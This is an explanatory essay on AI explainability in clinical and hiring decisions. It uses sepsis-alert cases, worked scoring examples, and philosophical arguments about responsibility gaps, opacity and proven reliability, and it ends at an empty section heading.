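# What Explanations Human Decision-Makers Need When Computational Tools Inform Their Decisions

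## What a computational tool tells a decision-maker and what an explanation adds

A decision support tool is a computational system whose output informs a person's decision. Doctors use such tools to estimate a patient's risk, recruiters to rank applicants, and judges to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Many of these tools are simple. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains which medical software the US Food and Drug Administration treats as a device, lists reminders, order sets, treatment guidelines and patient summaries alongside diagnostic aids. The decision-maker is the person who makes the final decision after seeing the output. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the patient, applicant or defendant.

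These tools are now common in hospitals. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. They used it most often to predict inpatients' risks or how their health would change.

Some early tools could show how they reached a result. MYCIN, a 1970s research program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used rules its builders had written by hand, and it could display the rules that led to a given diagnosis. Many later tools learn their rules from data, which can produce a formula with millions of terms. The research field of explainable AI develops ways to provide explanations for such tools, as MYCIN did for its diagnoses. An explanation here means information about why or how a tool produced an output. Whether a decision-maker needs an explanation, and for what purpose, is less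 obvious than the size of the field suggests.

### A flag against a doctor's judgment

Suppose an emergency department doctor examines a patient and diagnoses a passing viral illness. The hospital's software then flags the patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that calls for early treatment. The doctor can start antibiotics and intravenous fluids, against her own examination and without knowing the reason for the flag, or she can keep to her diagnosis and dismiss a flag that may reflect a pattern she missed. Following the tool when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which is difficult because the flag looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

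Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a real case of this kind. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was attending to an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse, following protocol, told him to start fluids. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid might end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in. Accounts differ on the treatment that followed. Scientific American reports that the woman received dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding volume, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that she received a slow infusion of fluids.

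Unlike Hart, Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, followed a sepsis alert she doubted. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays her interview with the Wall Street Journal. She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infection and some cost to him, and the test came back negative. "I can't know why," she said of such alerts. "I just have to do it." She believed that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could be disciplined if she was wrong. The hospital replied that its protocols are recommendations and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

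These cases are less alike than they look. Hart's objection did not touch the flag. The woman may well have had sepsis, and he would have been right to worry about the fluids all the same. No account of how the software arrived at its output would have settled that dispute; a fact about her kidneys did. Beebe's quarrel was with the flag itself, and there she had nothing to set beside her own impression. (One negative test shows very little about how accurate the alert is in general.)

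### Why users cannot follow the steps

A tool is opaque when its users cannot follow its steps from input to output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters: deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, users' lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning at the scale at which it operates. A company can end secrecy by publishing its model, and a hospital that lacks technical training can hire somebody who reads code. Neither step helps much when the model has so many interacting terms that even its builders cannot trace how it produced an output.

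The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already described that predicament for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque to her when, given her nature, she could not know them all. Most simulations run so many computations so fast that no person or group could in practice reproduce them. Eric Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats the opacity that Burrell traces to machine learning as a variant of Humphreys's notion.

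One weakness of the definition, which Beisbart (2021) raises in *Opacity thought through*, is that it leaves unclear what counts as an element. If we divide a computation into a few large stages, a scientist may know something about all of them, and the process is then not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This seems the better notion for the doctor, who wants to know why the flag is there and never planned to check the arithmetic.

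The decision-maker also wants to know now. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a process as opaque when the responsible agent cannot survey its steps in time. By that definition, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are opaque to everyone, since neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output as it appears, and perhaps they cannot always do so afterwards. Kenny Easwaran commented on the post that relying on human experts involves much the same opacity, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did what it did, but no such auditor exists for a language model. Human experts can also be asked for their reasons. A doctor cannot inspect a colleague's brain, but she can ask him why he reached his conclusion, and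 she usually gives his answer some weight.

### One score and what the doctor can learn about it

An invented tool, simple enough to work through on paper, shows what different kinds of information can do for her. The tool gives every patient a base of 10 points. It adds points for age, for heart rate and for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. It flags a patient at 60 or more. The patient in front of the doctor scores 75:

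75 = 10 (base) + 10 (age) + 25 (heart rate) + 30 (lactate)

If the screen shows only the flag, the doctor learns that the score is at least 60. If it shows the number, she learns that the score is 15 points above the threshold. Neither gives her a reason she could compare with her own. Scientific American reports that nurses at UC Davis Health had a similar complaint about a chest-worn sensor the hospital piloted, whose notifications flagged changes in vital signs without specifics.

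A feature attribution explains an output by assigning each input a share of it. We can derive one for this patient by setting each input in turn to a value that earns no points, leaving the others as they are, and measuring how far the score falls.

| Input set to zero points | Score | Fall, or share of the output | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 65 | 10 | yes |
| Heart rate | 50 | 25 | no |
| Lactate | 45 | 30 | no |

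The three shares and the base add up to 75, and lactate accounts for 30 of the 65 points above the base, or about 46%. The sum is this simple because the tool only adds. If lactate counted only in patients with a fast heart rate, the points could be divided in more than one way, and whether a given division accurately reflects how the tool works is a separate problem.

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago. Seizures can raise lactate by themselves, and the tool has no input for them. The attribution shows her that the lactate reading contributed the largest share of the score. Since the seizure may have caused that reading, she has a specific reason to doubt the flag. Tools often lack information of this kind. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models mostly analyse medical records, which leave out how patients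 walk and how they answer questions. The attribution does not show her whether 30 points is the right amount for such a lactate reading.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The table provides two. The score would have been 45 with normal lactate and 50 with a normal heart rate, and neither score would have raised a flag. Smaller changes would also work, because the patient is 15 points above the threshold and the flag begins at exactly 60, so any change that removes more than 15 points clears it. Age contributes only 10 points, so changing age alone would not clear the flag. Age therefore appears in the attribution but not in a counterfactual explanation that changes only one input. Both kinds of explanation describe the tool, not the patient's body. A drug that slowed the patient's heart enough would clear the flag without treating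 any infection.

This tool is an interpretable model because the doctor can follow it directly. For an opaque tool, she would have to rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method or a piece of generated text supplies after the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and a post hoc explanation may not be. Even with the interpretable score, the doctor can check every step by hand and still not know why lactate should earn up to 30 points rather than 15.

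A tool's track record may bear on a decision more directly than any explanation does, even though it does not explain the output. Suppose 40 of 100 earlier patients with a score of 75 turned out to have sepsis. If B is the benefit of treating a patient who has sepsis and C is the harm of treating one who does not, then treating patients with this score does more good than harm on average when 0.4 × B is greater than 0.6 × C, that is, when B is more than 1.5 times C. This condition is probably easy to meet for most patients. It was harder to meet for Hart's patient, because the fluids risked harming her whether or not she had sepsis.

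The figure of 40 in 100 also covers all patients with that score, including those whose doctors agreed with the flag. Suppose that doctors doubted the flag in 30 of the 100 cases, and that only 5 of those 30 patients had sepsis, compared with 35 of the other 70. The relevant frequency for a doctor who doubts the flag is then 5 in 30, or about 17%, and B has to be more than five times C. A track record helps with a disagreement only if it tracks disagreements separately, and hospitals do not always keep even an overall record. ASTP found that most hospitals evaluated predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of the models they used. Vendors and evaluators also do not always agree. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a health-record company, substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic points to clinical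 studies that found better outcomes, and to a second version that it claims performs better.

Finally, the doctor might receive a justification, which is information about why the decision itself is right, whether or not the tool used those grounds. For example, medical knowledge holds that high lactate in a patient with signs of infection suggests that the tissues are short of oxygen, that sepsis can kill quickly, and that early treatment helps. These facts would hold even if the tool had ignored lactate, so they don't explain how it produced the flag. A general argument for treating sepsis early could also accompany a mistaken flag as easily as a correct one. It justifies treating this patient only once the doctor has checked that it fits the case, and the seizure puts that in doubt.

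Regulators mix these kinds of information. Under US law, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. To support that review, the FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends a plain-language description of the software's inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results, along with relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. Most of this concerns the tool in general and its track record. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that flags a patient as needing treatment within the hour would therefore seem not to qualify for the exemption.

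### Knowing that, understanding why, and acting for reasons

The doctor can know that the patient scored 75 without understanding why. Understanding something means grasping how it depends on other things, and a person shows it by predicting and reasoning about new cases. For example, if a second patient has the same age and heart rate but normal lactate, the doctor can use the formula to calculate a score of 45. With only the first patient's attribution, she can guess the score, but she cannot be sure that the points are added together or how many points a moderately raised lactate would add.

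She also has to understand two things, why the tool produced the flag and why the patient is unwell, and understanding one does not mean she understands the other. She may be able to recompute the score in her head and still not know whether the patient has sepsis. An experienced clinician may understand the illness very well without knowing what the software did.

The usual account of why understanding matters to a decision-maker appeals to agency, the capacity to act for reasons in pursuit of one's own ends. Philosophers use "reason" in two senses. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent relied on. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not anybody noticed it. In Hart's emergency room, the charge nurse's motivating reasons were the flag and the protocol. The woman's failing kidneys were a normative reason against giving her fluids, whether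 or not Hart looked.

A tool does not rely on considerations as a nurse does, but we can loosely call the information that made a difference to its output its motivating reasons. The lactate reading was one of them. Whether it is also a good normative reason for giving this patient antibiotics depends on the seizure. The doctor can learn about the tool's motivating reasons from attributions and counterfactuals, if they are faithful. A justification offers normative reasons. A track record suggests how likely it is that there are good reasons for treatment, but does not identify them.

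If the doctor starts treatment only because the flag appeared, she still acts for a reason and pursues a goal of her own, the patient's recovery. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether that reason is good enough for someone who is accountable for the result.

An explanation that helps the doctor may not help the decision subject or the public, who may also ask for one. The decision subject has an interest in knowing why she was treated as she was and, in some settings, what to do next. A counterfactual may help an applicant by showing him that one more year of experience would have put him on the shortlist, but it is of little use to a patient who cannot choose her lactate level. The public, through its regulators, courts and elected bodies, has less use for an explanation of a single score and needs to know whether the tool works, whom it fails, and who is accountable for its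 use.

The main positions differ on what the doctor in the emergency room is missing. Some philosophers hold that she can decide responsibly only if she can weigh the reasons behind the tool's output against her own. Others reply that if a tool has proven reliable, she may follow it without knowing how it works. A third group argues that she needs a justification for the treatment, and that explaining how the tool works does not provide one. A fourth group starts from the people affected by her decision, and holds that whatever the doctor needs for herself, she owes the patient, and sometimes the public, an account of what she did.

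## The argument that responsible decisions require the tool's reasons

In 2022 the philosophers Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith worked out a detailed argument for the first position. It starts from the person whom a decision harms, asks who could answer to her for it, and only then turns to what the decision-maker has to know. Its steps are:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs somebody, it is desirable that some person deserves the blame.
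2. The people who built, approved or bought the tool often do not deserve it, because they could not foresee the particular error.
3. A person should therefore make the final decision and treat the tool's output as advice.
4. That person is responsible for a wrong only if she was in a position to know that she was committing it.
5. An opaque output can deprive her of that knowledge, and a suitable explanation can restore it.

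Baum and colleagues conclude that decision-makers need explanations in many cases, though not in all.

### Who can answer for a harmful decision

In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important post, and April, a Black woman, applies. If Herbert turned her down because of her race and gender, she could rightly blame him. But if a fully automated system ranked her last on the same grounds, no person would have excluded her, so there might be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004.

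Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a person in that role. First, a recruiter who risks blame will probably take more care. Second, justice seems to require it. They compare April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster and has nobody to resent. April's case seems different because many people set up and used the system that harmed her, so she should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone. A recruiter who only gave his reasons and regretted the decision would offer her less than that.

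Patients seem to want a responsible person too. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports a survey in which 84% of respondents said that keeping healthcare professionals involved would make AI more acceptable, more than chose any other option. The paper adds that an oncologist can supervise a tool only if she can see how it reached its recommendation. That may be right, but the survey result does not establish it, since a patient can want a doctor in charge without having a view on what the doctor needs to see.

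Baum and colleagues doubt that the makers or buyers of the system can usually be held responsible instead. Their responsibility would be indirect, meaning that they are directly to blame for something earlier that led to the outcome, such as a failure to test the product. With so many contributors, it is hard to find the one at fault, and companies can easily shift the blame to one another. Even a thoroughly tested tool can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way. Developers often cannot test for bias either, because their data do not record characteristics such as sexual orientation. The tool may even be the least biased that anybody could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong, although it still treats a few applicants unfairly.

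Herbert is better placed because he sees the particular recommendation before it takes effect and can refuse it. Companies that could have prevented the harm still share the responsibility.

### What Herbert cannot know

Putting Herbert in charge is not enough to make him responsible. Philosophers widely discuss an epistemic condition on responsibility, under which a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is aware, or could be aware, of what she is doing. For example, someone might flip a light switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocute her neighbour. She knows that she is turning on the light but has no way of knowing that she is electrocuting anyone, so she is not to blame for the electrocution. Baum and colleagues use a version of the condition in which an agent is responsible only if she is in a position to know her action "under relevant descriptions".

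Suppose that Herbert follows a recommendation to reject April. The recommendation results from a bias against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited the tool, and he has good reason to think it is unbiased. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. There is again a responsibility gap, even though a person made the decision.

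If an explanation cited race and gender, Herbert would know the tool was biased. But a biased tool may well rely on proxies, innocent-looking inputs that correlate with race. Suppose the explanation cites April's university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert may notice that the university is a historically Black college and that the postcode covers a mainly Black neighbourhood, and he can check how the tool ranks applicants with otherwise similar profiles. A recruiter who did not know these things would learn little from the same list.

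This step is weaker than it looks. Even after seeing the proxies, Herbert knows only that the tool may very well discriminate, which Baum and colleagues count as enough for him to be responsible. But a recruiter who has read anything about hiring software already knows this, though less precisely, without an explanation. We blame people for risks they knowingly take, so an explanation may only increase responsibility that Herbert already has.

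In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina is also less willing to excuse the decision-maker. She imagines a person who will adopt an animal if it is a dog, but who cannot see it and has only a classifier's estimate that it is one. The classifier has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in the photographs its developers used stood in snow, and it identifies wolves by the snow. Babushkina holds that a responsible person has to evaluate her reasons for believing such an output. Unless somebody has deceived or forced her, she remains free to look for the relevant information, and she may be to blame if her understanding of the situation deteriorates. Baum and colleagues could reply that Herbert relied on an accreditation he had good reason to trust. It is hard to say in general how much more checking a busy recruiter should do.

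Their second version of the case does not depend on a hidden bias. April is in the top ten applicants but not among the three the tool recommends. Herbert has read the ten applications himself and had placed her among the best three. His reasons are good but not conclusive: she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The tool may have a bug or a bias. Or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason not to hire her.

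Herbert cannot tell which is true, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues add that he would have the same problem if he wanted to damage the company by hiring somebody unsuitable. Whatever his goals are, he can no longer use them to guide the decision.

Baum and colleagues respond to the possible objection that such conflicts are rare. They argue that the tool's advice is pointless if it matches Herbert's view or if his own reasons are conclusive anyway. The advice could improve his decision only when it conflicts with reasons that are not conclusive, and in those cases the lack of an explanation undermines his responsibility.

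A small calculation supports the second half of the dilemma but not the first. Suppose that Herbert and the tool each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94%. Herbert's choice stays the same, but the agreement is useful because he can be much more confident in it. When they conflict, each is equally likely to be right (0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all cases), so he might as well toss a coin. If one had a better track record, Herbert could follow that one. Baum and colleagues concede this, but point out that the records may be equally good, or hard to establish for a task such as finding the best applicant.

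### What the explanation has to contain

Baum and colleagues think that Herbert would be best served by a reason explanation, which cites the tool's motivating reasons much as a colleague would give his reasons for a view. People usually explain what they did by naming one or two considerations out of many, and an explanation of a tool can be just as selective, provided that the information it names actually contributed.

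To settle the conflict, Herbert has to find out where his view and the recommendation differ. If the tool's data show that April has less experience than the other applicants, and Herbert thought she had more, the disagreement is one of fact, and he can look it up. In a disagreement of relation, Herbert accepts the tool's facts but thinks they support different conclusions or deserve different weights. A fact can also cancel the force of another, in which case it is called a disabler, or merely weaken or strengthen it. A reason explanation therefore has to state which facts mattered, how much weight each had, and what role each played.

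Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a scandal. Both Herbert and the tool have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her.

| Fact | Role in the tool's recommendation | Role in Herbert's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| April studied at Yale | would count for her, but the bribe cancels it | the same |
| Her mother bribed Yale | cancels the degree, and counts against April as a sign of poor integrity | cancels the degree, and counts for April as a sign of wealth and good connections |

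In this example, Herbert has low moral character. Once he sees how the tool reached its recommendation, he may decide that it undervalues connections, or that the post should go to somebody who got into a good university honestly. Either way he knows what he is doing, so the explanation makes him responsible for his decision even if it is a bad one.

A counterfactual explanation would tell him that without the bribe, the tool would have recommended April. To see what this leaves out, suppose the tool recommends applicants who score at least 60 points, and April has 45 points for her other merits and 20 for her degree.

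| Treatment of the bribe | Score with the bribe | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| It cancels the degree | 45 | 65 |
| It costs 15 points | 50 | 65 |
| It does both | 30 | 65 |

The counterfactual is true in every row, but Herbert needs to know which row describes the tool, because he agrees that the bribe cancels the degree but not that it should lose April points. He could not learn this from the simple attribution in the sepsis example either. In the last row, removing the degree leaves the score at 30, and removing the bribe raises it by 35. A tool that gave April 65 points for her other merits, ignored degrees and deducted 35 points for bribery would produce the same results. Herbert could distinguish the two tools by asking for the score with neither the bribe nor the degree, which is 45 for the tool in the last row and 65 for the alternative. With enough counterfactuals he could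 work out the role of each fact, and Baum and colleagues claim only that having to do so makes his task harder.

An opaque tool may not be able to supply explanations of this kind. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no reasoning inside the tool, or none that people could grasp. In that case, they would accept reasons taken from a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants. This is hard to reconcile with their own condition, because if the simpler model misdescribes what produced the recommendation, Herbert will wrongly believe that he knows what he is doing. Other philosophers object that the tool's own reasons are the wrong thing to ask for.

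### Agency as responsiveness to reasons

The claim that Herbert cannot guide his decision draws on a well-known theory of responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person has the control that responsibility requires when her action comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. She has to be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and there must be some circumstances in which she would act on a good reason to do otherwise. Baum and colleagues suggest that an opaque tool interferes with this, because the reasons behind its recommendation may be the ones that should settle April's application, and Herbert cannot act for reasons he has no access to.

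But a person can respond to a fact through an instrument. A sailor who steers by a compass responds to where north is, even if she doesn't know why the needle turns. Similarly, if the hiring tool works, its recommendations vary with the applicants' merits, and a recruiter who follows them responds to those merits indirectly. The sailor does need to know when the compass fails, such as when nearby iron pulls the needle off course, but she can know this without an explanation of any single reading.

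Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 account of meaningful human control, an idea that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, is compatible with both readings. It requires that the system as a whole respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. It also requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or operates it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A reason explanation would help Herbert to be that person, but so would a sound knowledge of the tool's limits, and for some errors the person might be a designer. Santoni de Sio's later paper with Giulio Mecacci, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as systems that are aligned with human reasons and capacities. Capacities matter because an explanation that Herbert cannot absorb gives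 him no control.

### Whether an opaque output gives the doctor knowledge

Herbert's second problem arises because he disagrees with the tool. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opacity undermines a decision-maker's knowledge even when he believes the output. In their case, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and her doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. But such systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether this prediction is correct, and the stakes are high. If he believes the prediction and it is right, they say, he is lucky to have a true belief, and luck is incompatible with knowledge. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is lucky in a similar way.

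Many philosophers spell out this idea as a safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. The doctor's belief seems to meet this condition if the system is working and highly reliable. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use a special version, Safety*, which requires that the belief could not easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective. They argue that his belief fails this condition, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

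Most doctors do not understand how the laboratory analyser that measures lactate works. It can break down, and a patient's life may depend on the reading, yet most of us would say that the doctor knows the lactate level. Perhaps the analyser differs from a tool that predicts whether cancer will return because the doctor can send a second sample, and a badly wrong value will often conflict with her other observations of the patient. She has little to compare a prediction about cancer with for years.

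If the argument succeeds, it fills a gap in the responsibility argument by showing that explanations are needed even without open disagreement. But it may also rule out decisions we consider responsible. Doctors constantly act on probabilities without knowing how a patient will fare, and we hold them responsible for acting reasonably on the information they have. A doctor who gives a 30% risk appropriate weight can answer for her decision even if she does not, strictly speaking, know that the figure is right.

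Other writers on medicine appeal to professional standards. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* starts from the expectation that doctors can trace or reconstruct the steps that led to a diagnosis. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), opacity prevents clinicians from evaluating a tool's reasoning and makes it hard to test its outputs against their own expertise. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends the demand for an explanation against the view that validating the tool is enough. However, even without software, good doctors often cannot trace or reconstruct their steps, because they act on a sense, built up over years, that something is wrong and cannot always say what it is.

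### Explanations as an aid to the doctor's judgment

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue more modestly that transparent tools tend to make doctors better and so benefit their patients. They call a tool transparent when it is practical for a medical practitioner to know the elements of its process that bear on her goals. They argue that this lets her engage critically with the tool, roughly as she would with a colleague. She examines the reasons for a recommendation, considers how they affect her own view, and then keeps or changes that view. In their view, a hospital should weigh this benefit against others, such as the greater accuracy that an opaque tool may offer. They do not hold that doctors need explanations to use a tool ethically, or that hospitals should always prefer transparent tools.

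In their first case, a doctor plans treatment X, but a transparent tool recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. The patient would have received the same treatment if she had simply deferred to an opaque tool, but she would not have learned about the association, which she can now use with the next patient. Lim and colleagues add an example from research, in which a model that predicted the outcomes of cardiac arrest patients on a form of mechanical life support gave weight to creatinine, a substance in the blood that reflects kidney function. Researchers then developed a new score, including creatinine, for deciding who should receive that treatment.

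In their second case, the doctor again disagrees with an opaque tool, but this one has proved more accurate than doctors, so staying with treatment X is worse for the patient in expectation. If the doctor switches to Y, she acts against her own judgment without learning where it went wrong. Lim and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, count this as a loss of integrity. They quote Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel's remark that such a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". The loss is real but probably small. Doctors routinely give up hunches when laboratory results contradict them, and few patients would want their doctor to protect her integrity if that meant worse treatment for them.

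In the third case, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient who is struggling to breathe is in cardiac arrest, and the tool confirms it. If the tool also identifies the breathing pattern that led to its prediction, the nurse can put the feeling into words and will watch for the pattern in future. The advice is useful even though it doesn't change the nurse's mind, which again counts against the first half of the dilemma that Baum and colleagues pose.

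These benefits depend on explanations that closely match how the tool works and that doctors can learn from. Because the benefits do not depend on anyone being to blame, Lim and colleagues can keep their conclusion even if the worry about responsibility gaps is mistaken.

### Whether there is a gap to close

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. If a machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They would replace it with the concept of a control gap, a discrepancy between the causal control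 an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. Peter Königs takes the milder view that responsibility gaps may occur but we need not be very concerned about them.

The objection implies that if the makers did everything they should have, nobody deserves blame for the harm April suffered. The contrast with Berta, which Baum and colleagues would point to, does not settle the matter. When a patient has a rare reaction to a properly tested drug, she may be owed care and compensation, but nobody need be to blame, even though many people made, approved and prescribed the drug. Perhaps discrimination is different because it insults as well as harms, but it is still odd to arrange for Herbert to be blameworthy just so that there is someone to blame.

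The argument from incentives is stronger. Even if nobody is to blame for an unfair rejection, it makes sense to want somebody who will try to prevent another. Companies can have that incentive too, for example under a law that makes them pay for harm regardless of fault. Baum and colleagues accept that such laws may be appropriate, and they present an informed decision-maker as one good way to secure responsibility, not the only one. Their case for Herbert depends on his ability to stop a particular error, which a company that pays afterwards cannot do.

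Blame is also only one form of responsibility that can be missing. *Four Responsibility Gaps* criticises both those who treat the responsibility gap as an intractable new problem and those who dismiss it as a false one, and it distinguishes several forms of responsibility. One is accountability. A doctor who cannot follow a tool may be unable to justify her decision to the patient, whoever is to blame for the outcome. Another is active responsibility, the ability to live up to one's professional obligations. Showing whether an engineer was negligent restores neither. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm that AI has caused simply by declaring that they do. That might give April somebody to answer her, but the declaration would come too late to have helped Herbert decide.

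### Blame without control, and decisions without time

A further objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. She calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when he takes the blame for a failure he had little control over. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator on board to intervene in an emergency. Baum and colleagues themselves describe that operator as the most salient candidate for blame, though not the only one. Explanations could make this problem worse, because after a bad decision a hospital could show that the warning was on the doctor's screen, whether or not she had time to read it or the authority to act on it.

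Authority is separate from knowledge. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who followed a sepsis alert she doubted, believed she needed a physician's approval to override it. An explanation might have given her better grounds for her doubt, but it would not have changed that belief.

Explaining a single output would not reveal some failures. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a registrar (a hospital doctor in training) who relies on a triage tool and sends a patient to be monitored when the patient needed comprehensive care. The patient deteriorates. A review finds that an update four days earlier had changed how the tool handled elderly patients, and that the registrar did not know. The provider can prove that the tool stayed within its approved limits, but nobody can prove that the registrar had adequate knowledge of the change. The paper proposes that when an update's effects exceed a set threshold,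 the provider should disclose the change, the hospital should acknowledge it, and the user should learn of it in a form that suits her role and the time she has. A provider that judges an update too minor to disclose would bear documented responsibility for that judgment. This proposal assigns responsibility to more people than the registrar, but a hospital could still misuse it by treating a click on a notice as proof that she had understood.

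Baum and colleagues can accept much of this. Under their epistemic condition, a doctor who had no real chance to take in an explanation does not deserve the blame, because she was not in a position to know what she was doing. They also note that a person who sees many recommendations is well placed to notice that a tool is malfunctioning, which can expose the fault of its developers. This is a fair philosophical reply, but Elish's objection is about what institutions do, and an institution looking for somebody to blame may not ask whether the doctor met the epistemic condition.

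Time pressure also limits the argument. Baum and colleagues grant that if self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, and an emergency leaves no time to hand over control with an explanation, full automation may be better even though it leaves a responsibility gap. They say the same of decisions with very low stakes, such as film recommendations, but think the stakes are too high for lethal autonomous weapons.

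Lim and colleagues likewise expect critical engagement to be worth less in emergency medicine, because it takes time. They cite a study of children whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, in which each additional minute before the ambulance crew arrived was associated with 12% lower odds of surviving to discharge. They do not conclude that explanations are useless there. In a 2023 interview study, some emergency practitioners wanted to know why a tool had made a diagnosis so that they could decide whether to order further tests. A 2024 study of emergency clinicians found less concern about this. The doctor with the sepsis flag has time to see how much lactate contributed and to remember the seizure, but not to examine how the tool weighs lactate in general.

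## The argument that proven reliability is enough

Doctors rely on laboratory analysers they do not understand, because technicians have tested the machines and the readings are nearly always close to the truth. Several philosophers think that similar evidence entitles a decision-maker to rely on an opaque tool without an explanation. In their view, requiring explanations could harm people if it led hospitals to choose tools that are easier to follow but more often wrong.

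### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue that proven reliability is enough. Buijsman (2023) quotes the main ones in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors who prescribed these drugs still acted responsibly, because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

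London adds that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The idea made a needlessly harmful operation look well founded until clinical trials showed that it was wrong. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it is in much of medicine, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how. He proposes that regulators limit each tool to the tasks at which it has proven accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because hospitals would judge tools by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

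Buijsman objects that aspirin and lithium are treatments, whereas a tool helps somebody to decide. A doctor who prescribes lithium can give a reason, such as that it helped similar patients in trials. London could answer that "a well-tested tool recommended it" is the same kind of reason. This seems partly right, but a lithium trial tests one drug in people with one illness, while the test of a tool covers thousands of outputs that depend on different combinations of inputs. A good average can hide a group of patients for whom the tool does badly. Averages in drug trials can also hide patients for whom the drug does badly, so the difference is one of degree.

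It is also unclear how often hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between them.

### What reliability involves

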